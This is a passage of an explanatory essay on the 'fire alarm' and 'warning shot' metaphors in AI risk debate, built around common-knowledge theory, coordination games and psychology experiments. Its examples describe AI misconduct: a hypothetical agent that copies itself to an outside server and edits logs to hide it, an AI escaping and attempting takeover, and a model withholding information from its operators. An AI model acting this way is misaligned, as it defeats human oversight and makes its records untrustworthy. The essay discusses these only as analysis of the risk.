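# Fire Alarms and Warning Shots in the Debate over AI Risk

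## What do "fire alarm" and "warning shot" mean in arguments about AI risk?

In arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence, "fire alarm" and "warning shot" are metaphors for an event that might alert people while they can still act. The danger is usually existential risk, the chance that a technology wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, introduced the fire alarm metaphor in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. "Warning shot" is harder to date, but *What is a "warning shot"?*, a page on the AI risk question-and-answer site AISafety.info, traces it to a 2019 article by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Many writers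 now use the two phrases interchangeably, but they originally meant different things.

### One incident, told twice

Suppose an AI agent at a laboratory, during a routine test, copies itself to a rented server outside the building and edits the logs to hide the transfer. An engineer notices within the hour and shuts it down, and nobody is harmed. An outside auditor writes a four-page report on the incident.

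In the first version, the auditor mails the report separately to the heads of the ten leading laboratories, without saying who else received it. Each head reads it alone and finds it frightening. Each would delay the next big training run if the other nine did the same, but would lose customers and staff by delaying alone. None of them knows whether the others received the report, or whether those who did dismissed it as a software bug. Each sees the others carrying on as usual, so each carries on too.

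In the second version, the auditor invites all ten heads into one room, reads the same four pages aloud and asks who would postpone the next run if everyone else did. All ten raise their hands. Each head now knows that the others would wait if everyone did, and that the rest know this too. They have learned nothing new about the AI, since they had each already read the report alone.

The sealed letters gave each head private evidence, meaning evidence that a person weighs without knowing whether others have it or interpret it the same way. Private evidence need not be secret, and even a front-page story can be private in this sense if its readers cannot tell how other readers interpreted it.

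An onlooker who had watched all ten letters arrive could also say that the heads had mutual knowledge of the escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses that term for a fact that each member of a group knows, whether or not they know that the others know it. In its example, every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each might think that only she knows. Then one student says aloud that the instructor told her he will be late again. This makes it common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

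Telling people what they already know can change what they do. The encyclopedia shows how with a puzzle, a variation on one that J. E. Littlewood published in 1953. In the smallest interesting case, two diners at a picnic, here named Ann and Bob, both have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so both know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner has sauce on her face, and that he will keep ringing a bell until everyone messy has wiped it off. At the first ring nobody moves. Ann then reasons that if her face were clean, Bob would have seen no sauce anywhere, realised that the cook meant him, and reached for a napkin. He didn't, so her face must be messy. Bob reasons the same way about her, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. With *k* messy diners, nobody moves for the first *k* − 1 rings, and all of them reach for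 napkins at the *k*th.

Ann knew before the announcement that someone was messy, but she didn't know whether Bob knew it. Her own face might have been clean, in which case Bob would have seen no sauce. After the announcement, she knew that he knew, and only then could she learn anything from his sitting still.

People can all know that they have seen the same evidence without knowing whether it alarmed the others, and this matters for AI. Reading the report aloud makes its contents common knowledge among the ten heads, but their alarm becomes common knowledge only when they raise their hands. If they had listened without reacting and left, each would have known that the others had heard everything, but would still have had to guess what they thought.

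### The main definitions

Yudkowsky's model was the fire alarm in an ordinary building, which "creates common knowledge, in the you-know-I-know sense", so that people can walk out without looking foolish. An alarm for AGI would make it common knowledge "that action is now due and socially acceptable". He had in mind a sign that AGI was close, and he considered feats such as Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and the later success of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, neither of which hurt anyone. He argued that no such alarm would ring before AGI arrived, though there might be plenty of "smoke", signs whose meaning people could keep disputing.

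On 26 March 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked on the AI Alignment Forum, *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* He defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant actors, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI. (He added that it would make them more supportive of "AI research", by which he presumably meant safety research.) In his example, an AI about as clever as a very clever politician, with goals its makers never intended, escapes and tries to take over the world, but gets only as far as North Korea before someone stops it. Kokotajlo later edited the post to specify that "substantial" meant more than half of the people who were sceptical or dismissive at the time would have to change their minds.

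That definition depends only on effect, so harm isn't required, and one reader suggested that a very well-written book could count. The standard is also very high. Another reader thought that even COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about pandemics, whereas AISafety.info calls COVID-19 a plausible warning shot about biological risk.

*Warning shot*, a topic page (last edited in September 2023) on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, instead defines a warning shot as "a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk" by making people worry more about future catastrophes. The invented incident with the escaped agent would not qualify, even if it changed many minds, because it was not a global catastrophe. The page calls any event that raises concern, catastrophic or not, a "warning sign", and defines a fire alarm as a warning sign that creates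 common knowledge that some technology actually poses an existential risk.

Yudkowsky wanted it to be common knowledge that people could act on AGI's approach without embarrassment, whereas under the EA Forum's definition of "fire alarm" the common knowledge is that the technology is dangerous. A group could easily have either kind of common knowledge without the other. The forum's definition of "warning shot" once required the new concern to be about *similar* catastrophes, but its editors later dropped that condition, according to the page's revision history.

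According to AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, fire alarms concern AI reaching a high level of capability and don't typically involve damage or misbehaviour, whereas warning shots typically do. A typical warning shot would be an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. An AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a typical fire alarm, but only if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. The same site's page on warning shots adds that some people use that term for any AI-caused event that inspires concern, and others only for disasters such as mass death.

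Writers still use the two terms loosely. In *AI fire alarm scenarios*, Peter McCluskey (2021) gave a 30% chance that one class of mishap would "cause a fire alarm", and his examples include AI employees causing a few spectacular problems, which AISafety.info would call warning shots. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* borrows Kokotajlo's threshold but applies it to a different group and requires a stronger response: more than half of policy-makers must want to stop AI development.

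The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy think tank, counts much smaller events as warning shots. IST's *Q&A* (2026) describes a scheme with five levels of severity for tracking warning shots of "loss of control", in which AI systems get around the limits people set for them. The early signs include a model withholding information from its operators. The third and fourth levels differ in whether anyone could still reverse what is happening. The scheme is meant to help policymakers recognize warning shots before a catastrophe occurs.

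### Three points on which the definitions differ

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of cases from other technologies, says that terms like "fire alarm" and "warning shot" "are used inconsistently". Definitions differ on what kind of event counts, how it must affect people's beliefs about AI, and whether people must know what others now believe.

| Usage | What the event is | What it does to beliefs about AI | Must people know what others believe? |
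|---|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm, Yudkowsky | A sign that AGI is near | Makes action seem due; the sign itself may be weak evidence | Yes |
| Fire alarm, EA Forum | Any event that raises concern | Establishes that the technology is an existential risk | Yes |
| Warning shot, Kokotajlo | Any event | Changes the minds of more than half the sceptics | No |
| Warning shot, EA Forum | A global catastrophe | Raises concern about later catastrophes | No |
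| Warning shot in the broad sense, AISafety.info | Anything an AI causes | Inspires concern | No |

An event can be a warning shot, a fire alarm, both or neither, because it can score high on one of these points and low on another. If seven of the ten laboratory heads had been sceptics and the sealed letters converted four of them, Kokotajlo's condition would hold among the ten, but there would be no fire alarm, because none of the four would know about the other three. If the same conversions happened in the room with hands raised, the escape would be a warning shot and would also serve as a fire alarm.

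In another version of the example, the ten watch an AI prove a famous theorem instead of watching the escape. They had all agreed in public beforehand that such a proof would mean AGI was near and that they would then have to act. The proof is a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, but it is not a warning shot on any definition that requires harm. Real milestones have mostly been neither. AISafety.info lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as tasks that many people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI managed them, but no general agreement followed that AGI was near.

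The contrast is sharpest if we treat a warning shot as private evidence and a fire alarm as a source of common knowledge. This is a reconstruction, and not every author would accept it. Kokotajlo counts the people whose minds change and doesn't ask whether those people know of one another. A global catastrophe in the EA Forum's sense would be about as public as an event can get. A recent post, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), even lists suddenness among the conditions for a successful warning shot, so that societies experience "a moment" together. That comes close to making common knowledge a condition.

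Still, the reconstruction captures a real difference between the definitions. People changing their minds one at a time, each unsure what the others think, is enough to meet every definition of "warning shot" in the table, but no definition of "fire alarm".

### Continuous takeoff

Many people expected AI to fail visibly before it could fail fatally, usually because they forecast a continuous takeoff, in which AI becomes very powerful without a sudden jump in capability. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and it will already transform the world. His test of this forecast, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports it, is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles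 within a single year; at present a doubling takes about 25 years. He still gave a fast takeoff roughly one chance in three. The older name, "slow takeoff", is misleading because continuous progress can be very quick. In the forecast by Tom Davidson that Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Early failures follow fairly naturally from a continuous takeoff. If weaker systems come first and are useful, companies will use them, and some will go wrong while they are strong enough to do damage but too weak for it to be fatal. Astral Codex Ten expects that in such a world people could test AIs slightly below human level and win government support, whereas a sudden jump would give little warning. But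 even if people have the chance to see early failures, the argument leaves open whether they would also learn how everyone else had interpreted them.

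## Why can a weak public signal move people when strong private evidence does not?

Each of the ten laboratory heads with a sealed letter had to judge both how likely the danger was and how likely the others were to act. They were in what game theorists call a coordination game, where acting is worthwhile only if enough others act too. The two-player version below uses invented numbers and is small enough to work through by hand.

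### A game for two laboratories

Carla and Dev run rival laboratories. On the same morning, each must decide whether to postpone a training run, without seeing what the other decides. The runs are dangerous with probability *p*. A laboratory that carries on as usual gets a payoff of 0. Postponing lowers a laboratory's payoff by 1. If both postpone, each avoids a harm of 10 if the danger is real, so each gets 10*p* − 1 on average. A laboratory that postpones alone prevents no harm and also loses customers to its rival, so its payoff is −4 in all.

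Let *q* be the chance, as Carla sees it, that Dev postpones. For her, postponing is worth

*q*(10*p* − 1) + (1 − *q*)(−4) = *q*(10*p* + 3) − 4,

which is better than 0 only when *q* is above 4/(10*p* + 3).

Suppose Carla gets the auditor's report in a sealed letter and finds it convincing, so that *p* = 0.9. She doesn't know whether Dev got a letter too, and he looks as busy as ever, so she puts *q* at 0.2. Postponing is then worth 0.2 × 12 − 4 = −1.6, so she carries on.

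Now suppose there was no letter, but a famous researcher resigns on live television. People resign for many reasons, so Carla puts the probability of danger at only *p* = 0.3. But people in the industry have said for years that they would all pause if he quit, and she knows that Dev is watching the same broadcast, so she puts *q* at 0.95. Postponing is worth 0.95 × 6 − 4 = +1.7, so she postpones, even though she thinks the danger is only a third as likely as she did after reading the letter.

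| Probability of danger (*p*) | What each gains if both postpone | Postponing pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 (so never) |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.31 |

Even if Carla were certain of the danger, she would need to think Dev at least 31% likely to join her before she postponed. With *q* at 0.2, no further evidence about the AI could change her mind. If *p* is 0.1 or less, postponing gains nothing even if Dev joins her. A public signal can therefore be weak, but it must leave people thinking the danger is likely enough to make postponing together worthwhile.

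Private evidence is sometimes enough. Carla's letter should have raised *q* as well as *p*, because if the danger is real, Dev has probably seen signs of it too, and *q* only has to reach one third. The figure of 0.2 makes sense only if Carla has reason to doubt that Dev knows what she knows and would act on it. For example, if she thinks that only one rival in five received the letter, *q* cannot exceed 0.2 even if every recipient would postpone.

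The game also shows the limits of a public signal. If Carla expects Dev to carry on, she loses 4 by postponing, however dangerous the runs are, and the same is true for him. Carrying on together is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing course alone, even when the danger is common knowledge. The two heads could watch the broadcast together, agree that it was alarming, and still carry on. Carla responded to the resignation because the industry had long understood that everyone would pause if this man resigned. A fire drill gives office workers the same sort of understanding, and in the first section's example the auditor supplied it by asking who would postpone if everyone else did.

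The value of some precautions doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Suppose Carla can protect her own laboratory from a harm worth 10 by moving its models off rented servers, at a cost of 1. Her expected gain is 10*p* − 1 whatever Dev does, so *q* no longer matters. That gain is 8 after the sealed letter and 2 after the televised resignation, so the stronger evidence gives her the stronger reason to act, even though it is private. Whether a warning is public matters more when two rivals must slow down together, because each needs some assurance about the other. Somebody deciding whether to secure a server or change careers may need only the evidence.

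### The formal definition

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Nozick described the idea of common knowledge in his 1963 doctoral dissertation, Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical treatment in 1967, and David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in his book *Convention* (1969).

Lewis started from a state of affairs that people can observe, such as an announcement over a loudspeaker. On his definition, a fact is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs *A* holds and meets three conditions:

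1. Everyone in the group has reason to believe that *A* holds.
2. *A* indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that *A* holds.
3. *A* indicates the fact in question to everyone.

Here, *A* "indicates" *B* if anyone with reason to believe *A* thereby has reason to believe *B*. If Carla hears the loudspeaker in a crowded hall, she has reason to think that Dev heard it. If she credits him with the same background knowledge and common sense as herself, she also has reason to think that he has reason to think that she heard it, and so on without end. Lewis wrote of *reasons* to believe, which people can have without working through the endless series.

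Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gave the mathematical version that economists use. It starts with a list of possible states of the world. Each person's information partition divides the list into groups of states that she can't tell apart. She knows something is true if it is true in every state in the group that contains the actual state.

Suppose an AI may have escaped from a laboratory, and the auditor will tell Carla if it has. Carla would then send Dev a note, and Dev would send a reply, but either might go astray. There are four possible states:

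- State 1: no AI escaped, so nobody wrote to anyone.
- State 2: an AI escaped and Carla wrote to Dev, but her note went astray.
- State 3: an AI escaped and Carla's note arrived, but Dev's reply went astray.
- State 4: an AI escaped and both the note and the reply arrived.

Carla can't tell state 2 from state 3, since she has heard nothing back in either, so her partition is {1}, {2, 3}, {4}. Dev has received nothing in states 1 and 2, and in states 3 and 4 he doesn't know whether his reply arrived, so his partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4}.

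In state 4, both of them know about the escape. Carla knows that Dev knows, because she has his reply, and Dev knows that Carla knows, because she wrote to him. But Dev doesn't know that Carla knows that he knows. He can't rule out state 3, in which Carla is wondering whether her note reached him.

Aumann's test for common knowledge links any two states that at least one person can't tell apart. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state that can be reached from the true one through a chain of these links. Here Dev can't tell state 4 from state 3, Carla can't tell 3 from 2, and Dev can't tell 2 from 1. No AI escaped in state 1, so the escape isn't common knowledge, even though both heads are sure it happened.

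If a news bulletin now goes out whenever there has been an escape, with both heads watching, Dev can tell state 1 from state 2, and his partition becomes {1}, {2}, {3, 4}. The chain from state 4 then runs back through 3 and stops at 2. An AI escaped in all three of those states, so the escape is common knowledge. Yet in state 4 Carla's group is still {4} and Dev's is still {3, 4}, so neither head has learned anything new about the AI or about which notes arrived. The bulletin changed only what Dev would have known in state 2. This matters even though the actual state is 4, because Dev can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 Carla couldn't rule out state 2.

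The same paper proves that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those updated probabilities must be equal. Each person's probability is a clue to that person's evidence, so ideal reasoners would keep adjusting until they agreed. If two laboratory heads publicly and persistently disagree about a danger, they must have started with different prior probabilities or reasoned less than ideally.

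### Why confirmations may not be enough

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, proved that in some coordination games Carla and Dev could not settle the matter by writing more notes. In his game, only one of the two players learns which situation they are in. If the situation calls for action, her computer automatically sends a message, the other player's computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a small chance ε of getting lost, and each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

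The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* puts the probability that no message goes out at 0.51. The reasoning can be adapted to Carla and Dev, with Carla as the informed player. In this version, when the danger is real, each gains 2 if both postpone, and one who postpones alone loses 4, as in the table's row for *p* = 0.3. Each therefore needs *q* to be above two thirds to postpone.

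1. If there is no danger, Carla carries on, because she has nothing to gain by postponing.
2. If Dev has received no message, either there is no danger (probability 0.51) or there is one and Carla's message got lost (probability 0.49ε). When ε is small, the first is far more likely. Dev expects Carla to carry on, so he does too.
3. Suppose that Carla knows of the danger but has received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, which has probability ε, or it arrived and Dev's confirmation got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely. Carla therefore thinks it more likely than not that Dev has received nothing and will carry on. Her *q* is below one half, when she needs two thirds, so she carries on.
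4. Suppose that Dev has received one message and sent a confirmation, but has heard nothing more. He compares the same two possibilities and reaches the same conclusion, and the argument then repeats for every longer exchange.

If one message in a hundred gets lost, the first ten will all arrive about nine times in ten. Both heads will then be certain of the danger, and certain of each other's certainty to several levels, yet rational players would still carry on. If a loudspeaker announced the danger to both of them instead, postponing together would be an equilibrium.

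Rubinstein called the example paradoxical, and few people would hold back after ten confirmations. The result also depends on the payoffs. In step 3 Carla's *q* is only just below one half. If postponing together gained her 8, as in the row for *p* = 0.9, she would need a *q* of only one third, and the argument would fail at that step. It would then be an equilibrium for Carla to postpone once she knew of the danger and for Dev to postpone after a single message. People need less confirmation when the gain from acting together is large compared with the loss from acting alone.

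Still, the result doesn't depend on the odd mechanics of automatic e-mail. According to a later paper, *Faulty Communication*, it also holds when messages are timed more realistically, and in groups of more than two whose members meet publicly but never all at once. Ten laboratory heads who met over lunch in overlapping groups of three or four could have the same problem.

Nothing in ordinary life is perfectly public, since someone may always miss the signal. Game theorists therefore use a looser standard than common knowledge, called common *p*-belief, where *p* is a required level of confidence and is unrelated to the danger. At a level of 95%, everyone thinks the event is at least 95% likely, everyone thinks it at least 95% likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. *Beyond unison*, a paper on how people make music together, explains that when the level is close to 100%, people can behave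 roughly as they would under common knowledge.

A crackling loudspeaker that each listener has a 5% chance of missing meets the 95% standard, because anyone who hears it can be 95% sure that the other person did too. The e-mails never meet that standard, because however long the exchange, whoever sent the last message thinks the message is slightly more likely than not to have been lost. The size of the doubt at each level is what matters for Carla, and adding levels doesn't shrink it.

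### When people rely too much on a public signal

Public signals that move people easily can also move them in the wrong direction. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) studied a model in which everyone wants to choose an action that suits the facts and is close to what others choose. Each person has a private estimate of the facts, and everyone sees the same public estimate.

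Let *a* be the precision of the public estimate and *b* the precision of the private one, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. Let *c*, between 0 and 1, be how much people care about matching one another. Somebody who cared only about the facts would give the public estimate a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*). In equilibrium people give it a weight of

*a*/(*a* + *b*(1 − *c*)),

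which is larger whenever *c* is above 0. They lean on the public estimate because it is also their best clue to what everyone else will do. If the two estimates are equally precise and *c* is 0.75, the weight on the public one goes up from one half to four fifths.

In this model, better public information always helps people who have no private information. Morris and Shin found that it can help or harm people who have some. Suppose the private estimates are ten times as precise as the public one and *c* is again 0.75. The most accurate combined estimate would give the public estimate about 9% of the weight, but people give it about 29%. The average squared error of their actions is then about a third larger than it would be with no public estimate.

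Many readers took this as an argument against openness. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the result favours openness, since more public information is harmful only in very special circumstances. The algebra supports this. Making the public estimate slightly more precise does harm only if *b*(1 − *c*)(2*c* − 1) is greater than *a*. Even at the least favourable value of *c*, which is 0.75, the private estimates must be more than eight times as precise as the public one for more precision to do harm. If the two are equally precise at that value, the public estimate reduces the average squared error by about a third.

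The special case may be plausible for AI, because a laboratory's own staff can know much more about a system than anyone outside does. If they care a lot about doing what the rest of the industry does, they may give too much weight to a public rumour of disaster. By the same mathematics, they may also give too much weight to a public reassurance, and carry on despite having much better evidence that something is wrong.

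### Coordination in the laboratory

The theory assumes that people care what others know, and psychologists have tested this. Kyle Thomas and Steven Pinker of Harvard University, with Peter DeScioli and Omar Haque, reported the best-known test in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). It consisted of four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

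In one scenario, participants played a butcher or a baker. The baker could work alone for a modest profit or make hot dog buns, which paid better only if hot dogs fetched a good price that day and the butcher made them. One group learned the day's price from a messenger and had no reason to think their partner knew it. In two other groups, the messenger also told participants something about what their partner knew, which gave them one or two further levels of shared knowledge. The last group heard the price over a public loudspeaker.

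Thomas told the Harvard Gazette (*Understanding common knowledge*, 2015) that about 15% of people tried to coordinate when they had only private knowledge, about 50% when they had shared knowledge, and about 85% when they had common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* puts the first figure nearer 10% and the second just under 50% for both levels of shared knowledge. The extra level of shared knowledge therefore made little difference, whereas the loudspeaker made a large one. Thomas and his co-authors concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that justifies trying to coordinate.

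All the participants knew the price for certain, and only their knowledge of their partner varied. In terms of the game above, the experimenters changed *q* and left *p* alone. The result is good evidence that second-order beliefs (beliefs about what others believe) can determine whether people act. But nobody in the experiment got a weak signal, so the claim that people would act on a *weak* public signal after ignoring a strong private one still rests on the arithmetic.

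Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2022) ran three preregistered studies of larger groups, with 5,580 people. Participants played a game in which the group benefits only if its members together contribute a minimum amount, and the researchers varied what each participant knew about the others' knowledge of that minimum. They proposed that common knowledge increases cooperation by making people less uncertain about what the others will do, which is the role *q* plays for Carla.

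People don't always insist on common knowledge, though. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports three experiments with 802 people. They played a two-person game in which players could share knowledge to various depths but could never reach common knowledge. Many tried to coordinate anyway, even when they shared very little knowledge and failure carried a large penalty. A person who behaves like this may well act on private evidence, because she assumes too readily that others have it too.

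A recent paper helps to explain why people do both. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) pointed out that a loudspeaker in the earlier coordination experiments might have prompted people to coordinate without their thinking about anyone's knowledge, much as the full moon prompts corals to release their eggs and sperm at the same time. So they told people stories about two neighbours, Edward and Sally, and asked what Edward believed about Sally's beliefs. In one story, the two are watering their garden together when a car crashes in front of them. In another, only Edward sees the crash. Sally's roommate tells her about the crash and that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't find out that she knows.

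When Edward and Sally witnessed a crash or another event together, the 60 participants rated their certainty that Edward knew of it at about 88 out of 100 on average. Their certainty fell only to about 76 for a belief with two layers ("Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash") and to about 73 for one with six. The researchers also showed them a sentence with eighteen layers, too many for anyone to follow, and asked whether Edward would have reason to believe it. When the event was public, 63% said yes. When only one character knew about the other's knowledge, 23% said yes, though the correct answer was no. In a second study, 57 people watched animated films of two security guards who see somebody spill coffee. The figures were about 90% when the guards could see each other and 18% when each saw the spill from a hiding place.

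De Freitas and colleagues concluded that people can recognise that a public event creates endless layers of knowledge without having to work through the layers, but that they also tend to assume common knowledge when the situation doesn't justify it. Two of the three researchers made this mistake while designing the studies, and the third caught it. The samples were small, and participants judged invented characters without staking money on their answers. Still, the findings suggest that Carla could go wrong in two ways. She might see Dev working as usual and underestimate his alarm, or she might be so alarmed herself that she takes his alarm for granted.

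### When one helper is enough

Some emergencies are what game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma rather than a coordination game. If a man collapses in the street, only one passer-by needs to phone for an ambulance. Everyone wants somebody to do it, but each would rather it were somebody else. A high *q* is then a reason to leave the job to others, whereas in a coordination game it is a reason to act.

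Thomas, Pinker and colleagues tested such a case in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016). In the bystander effect, each person is less likely to help when more potential helpers are present. The usual explanation is that responsibility spreads across the group. The researchers suspected that people also work out what the others know, and shirk when they expect someone else to feel obliged to help.

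In their experiments, as the British Psychological Society describes them, participants belonged to groups of two or five and earned $1 a day. Anyone who helped lost half of that day's pay, but if nobody helped, everyone paid a $1 fine. Participants heard either over a loudspeaker or from a messenger that somebody needed help. The messenger might also tell them what other group members knew.

With these payoffs, a selfish and rational player who thinks that nobody else knows about the need will always help, because she gets 50 cents if she helps and nothing if she doesn't. If the need is common knowledge and all the players follow the same strategy, each will help just often enough to leave the others indifferent between helping and doing nothing. This happens when each player faces a 50% chance that nobody else helps. In a group of two, each then helps half the time, and nobody helps 25%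 of the time. In a group of five, each helps only about 16% of the time, and nobody helps about 42% of the time. In theory, then, common knowledge makes each person less likely to help, and a larger group is more likely to do nothing.

The participants followed the same general pattern. When the need was common knowledge, people in groups of five were less willing to help than people in pairs, which is the ordinary bystander effect. When it wasn't, willingness rose and fell as the experimenters added levels of knowledge. A participant who believed that she alone knew would tend to help. If she found out that another member knew and believed himself to be the only one, she could leave it to him. But if she learned that he had secretly found out she knew, she had a reason to help, because he might be planning to leave it to her. Pinker writes in Behavioral Scientist that the ordinary bystander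 effect presumes common knowledge and results when rational people in this dilemma each play their best available strategy.

This is another possible reason groups fail to react in an emergency. The usual explanation for the smoke-filled room experiment that Yudkowsky cites is that people see calm faces around them and decide that nothing is wrong. But people who know something is wrong can also do nothing if each expects someone else to deal with it. A public announcement would help when people think nothing is wrong, but it could make them more likely to leave a known problem to others.

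Responses to AI risk include both kinds of task. For ten laboratories, slowing down together is a coordination game. But if one report to the authorities would be enough, common knowledge that all ten have seen the escape may tempt each to leave the reporting to another. An announcement naming who should report would remove that temptation, just as a first-aider in a crowd points at one person and tells her to phone for an ambulance.

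## Why did Yudkowsky say there would be no fire alarm for AGI, and was he right about how alarms work?

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay gives fear of looking foolish as another reason why people who notice a danger do nothing about it. He was writing against the view that AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful work on its safety yet. People who held that view were in effect waiting for an event that would make it clear to everybody that AGI was close and that it was time to start, but he thought no such event would come.

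Yudkowsky borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Someone who honestly believed there was nothing to do yet would at least have a timetable for what to do later. Yudkowsky suspected that the people waiting to act on AGI had no timetable and were just putting things off.

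### The argument step by step

People who see smoke coming from under a door and stay in their seats usually think they are unsure whether there is a fire. Yudkowsky thought that they misread their own feelings, and that they are really worried that the others in the room may see things differently. His evidence was that people get up readily for a fire alarm, although an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. He couldn't remember ever hearing an alarm that was caused by a real fire. If doubt about the fire were holding people back, they would hesitate more over an alarm than over smoke.

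So the alarm must do something besides supply evidence. On his account, it creates common knowledge that nobody will lose face by walking out. Because embarrassment falls mainly on a person who leaves alone, leaving is a coordination game like the one between Carla and Dev, and the alarm solves it by raising *q*.

Yudkowsky then argued that no sign of AGI could work like a fire alarm, because people would always be able to disagree about what the sign meant. He pointed out that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. If the leaders of a field can be so wrong, people further from the research have even less chance of seeing what is coming. An AI researcher who finds her own work hard and has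 no idea how to build AGI will feel the same whether AGI is fifty years off or someone else has nearly built it.

Milestones don't settle the matter either. When a machine first beats people at a task, machines may have become more intelligent, or the task may have needed less intelligence than people thought. The first tasks machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

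Invented numbers show how this can divide two observers who both reason correctly. Before a famous chess match, an enthusiast and a sceptic both give a 20% chance that AGI is near, and both think that if it is, the computer has a 90% chance of winning. The enthusiast thinks that if AGI is far away, the computer still has a 50% chance of winning through some narrow trick, while the sceptic puts that chance at 80%. After the computer wins, the enthusiast should raise her estimate that AGI is near to 31%, and the sceptic only to 22%.

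Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue's victory had mostly shown that chess was easy, whereas AlphaGo's methods were general enough to make him take notice. But he didn't claim to know whether a computer Go champion meant AGI was ten years away, and he thought nobody else knew either.

Leading researchers had published tests of when to worry, and Yudkowsky thought all of them would be met too late. Some researchers said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it. Others would believe it when their work stopped feeling so difficult, but work at the frontier will always feel difficult because laboratories pay researchers to do difficult things. A third group was waiting for an AI that seemed smart in conversation, which to Yudkowsky meant waiting for AGI itself. That last judgement has aged badly. One reader later asked whether ChatGPT was already AGI, since it seemed pretty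 smart in conversation. Still, people could argue about the answer, as he had predicted they would about any sign.

He also thought that most confident claims that AGI was far away were not based on a forecast. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that it was far away, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them. The other said a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which a recent result had been 50 to 60%. Soon afterwards a new paper reached about 70%. Yudkowsky argued that people who can't say what is impossible within two years shouldn't claim to know what is impossible within ten.

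His other example was a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues (2017). Some estimated when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached a 50% probability after 44 years. Others estimated when every *occupation* could be automated in the same sense, and their forecast reached 50% after 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap to mean that respondents were saying what sounded respectable. A reader of the essay suggested a more mundane explanation. The occupations group had first estimated dates for a series of particular jobs, and may have pushed each date back to keep it later than the one before.

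He concluded from this that nothing short of a running AGI would be an unmistakable sign that everyone agreed on. He also expected institutions that had ignored AGI to respond badly even to a frightening event, based on what he called the law of continued failure. His example was a country that protects bank accounts with nine-digit passwords. He argued that it would not become competent after the next theft of a hundred million passwords, because a competent country would never have used such passwords. He supported this expectation mostly with analogy and with his experience that donors who planned to give "next year" often had the same plan a year later.

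Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky offers a thought experiment. Suppose Carla thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, but feels too unsure to support some policy. Now suppose everyone else on Earth also puts the chance at 50%, and everyone agrees that the policy is the right response to those odds. If she then finds the policy much easier to support, Yudkowsky argues, uncertainty about the date wasn't what held her back, because her estimate hasn't changed.

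This is a good test of whether other people's beliefs matter to Carla, but it doesn't show that embarrassment is the reason. If the policy is a joint pause, it becomes worth much more to her once everyone supports it, so her earlier reluctance was sensible. She may also trust the 50% figure more when the whole world shares it than when it was only her own guess, in which case some of her unease was about AGI itself. Yudkowsky's advice was to act despite the unease, which suits safety research much better than a pause that needs her rivals to join.

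Yudkowsky's claim was narrower than the slogan "no fire alarm" suggests. He allowed for smoke, and he referred to AlphaGo and a couple of other results as possible "shots across the bow". He was writing mainly about whether AGI was near, so he said very little about accidents that might show it to be dangerous. An AI that badly hurt somebody could convince many people of the danger while giving them almost no evidence about when AGI would arrive. Only the law of continued failure applies to such an accident, and it concerns how well people would respond, not whether they would get the evidence.

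### The smoke-filled room

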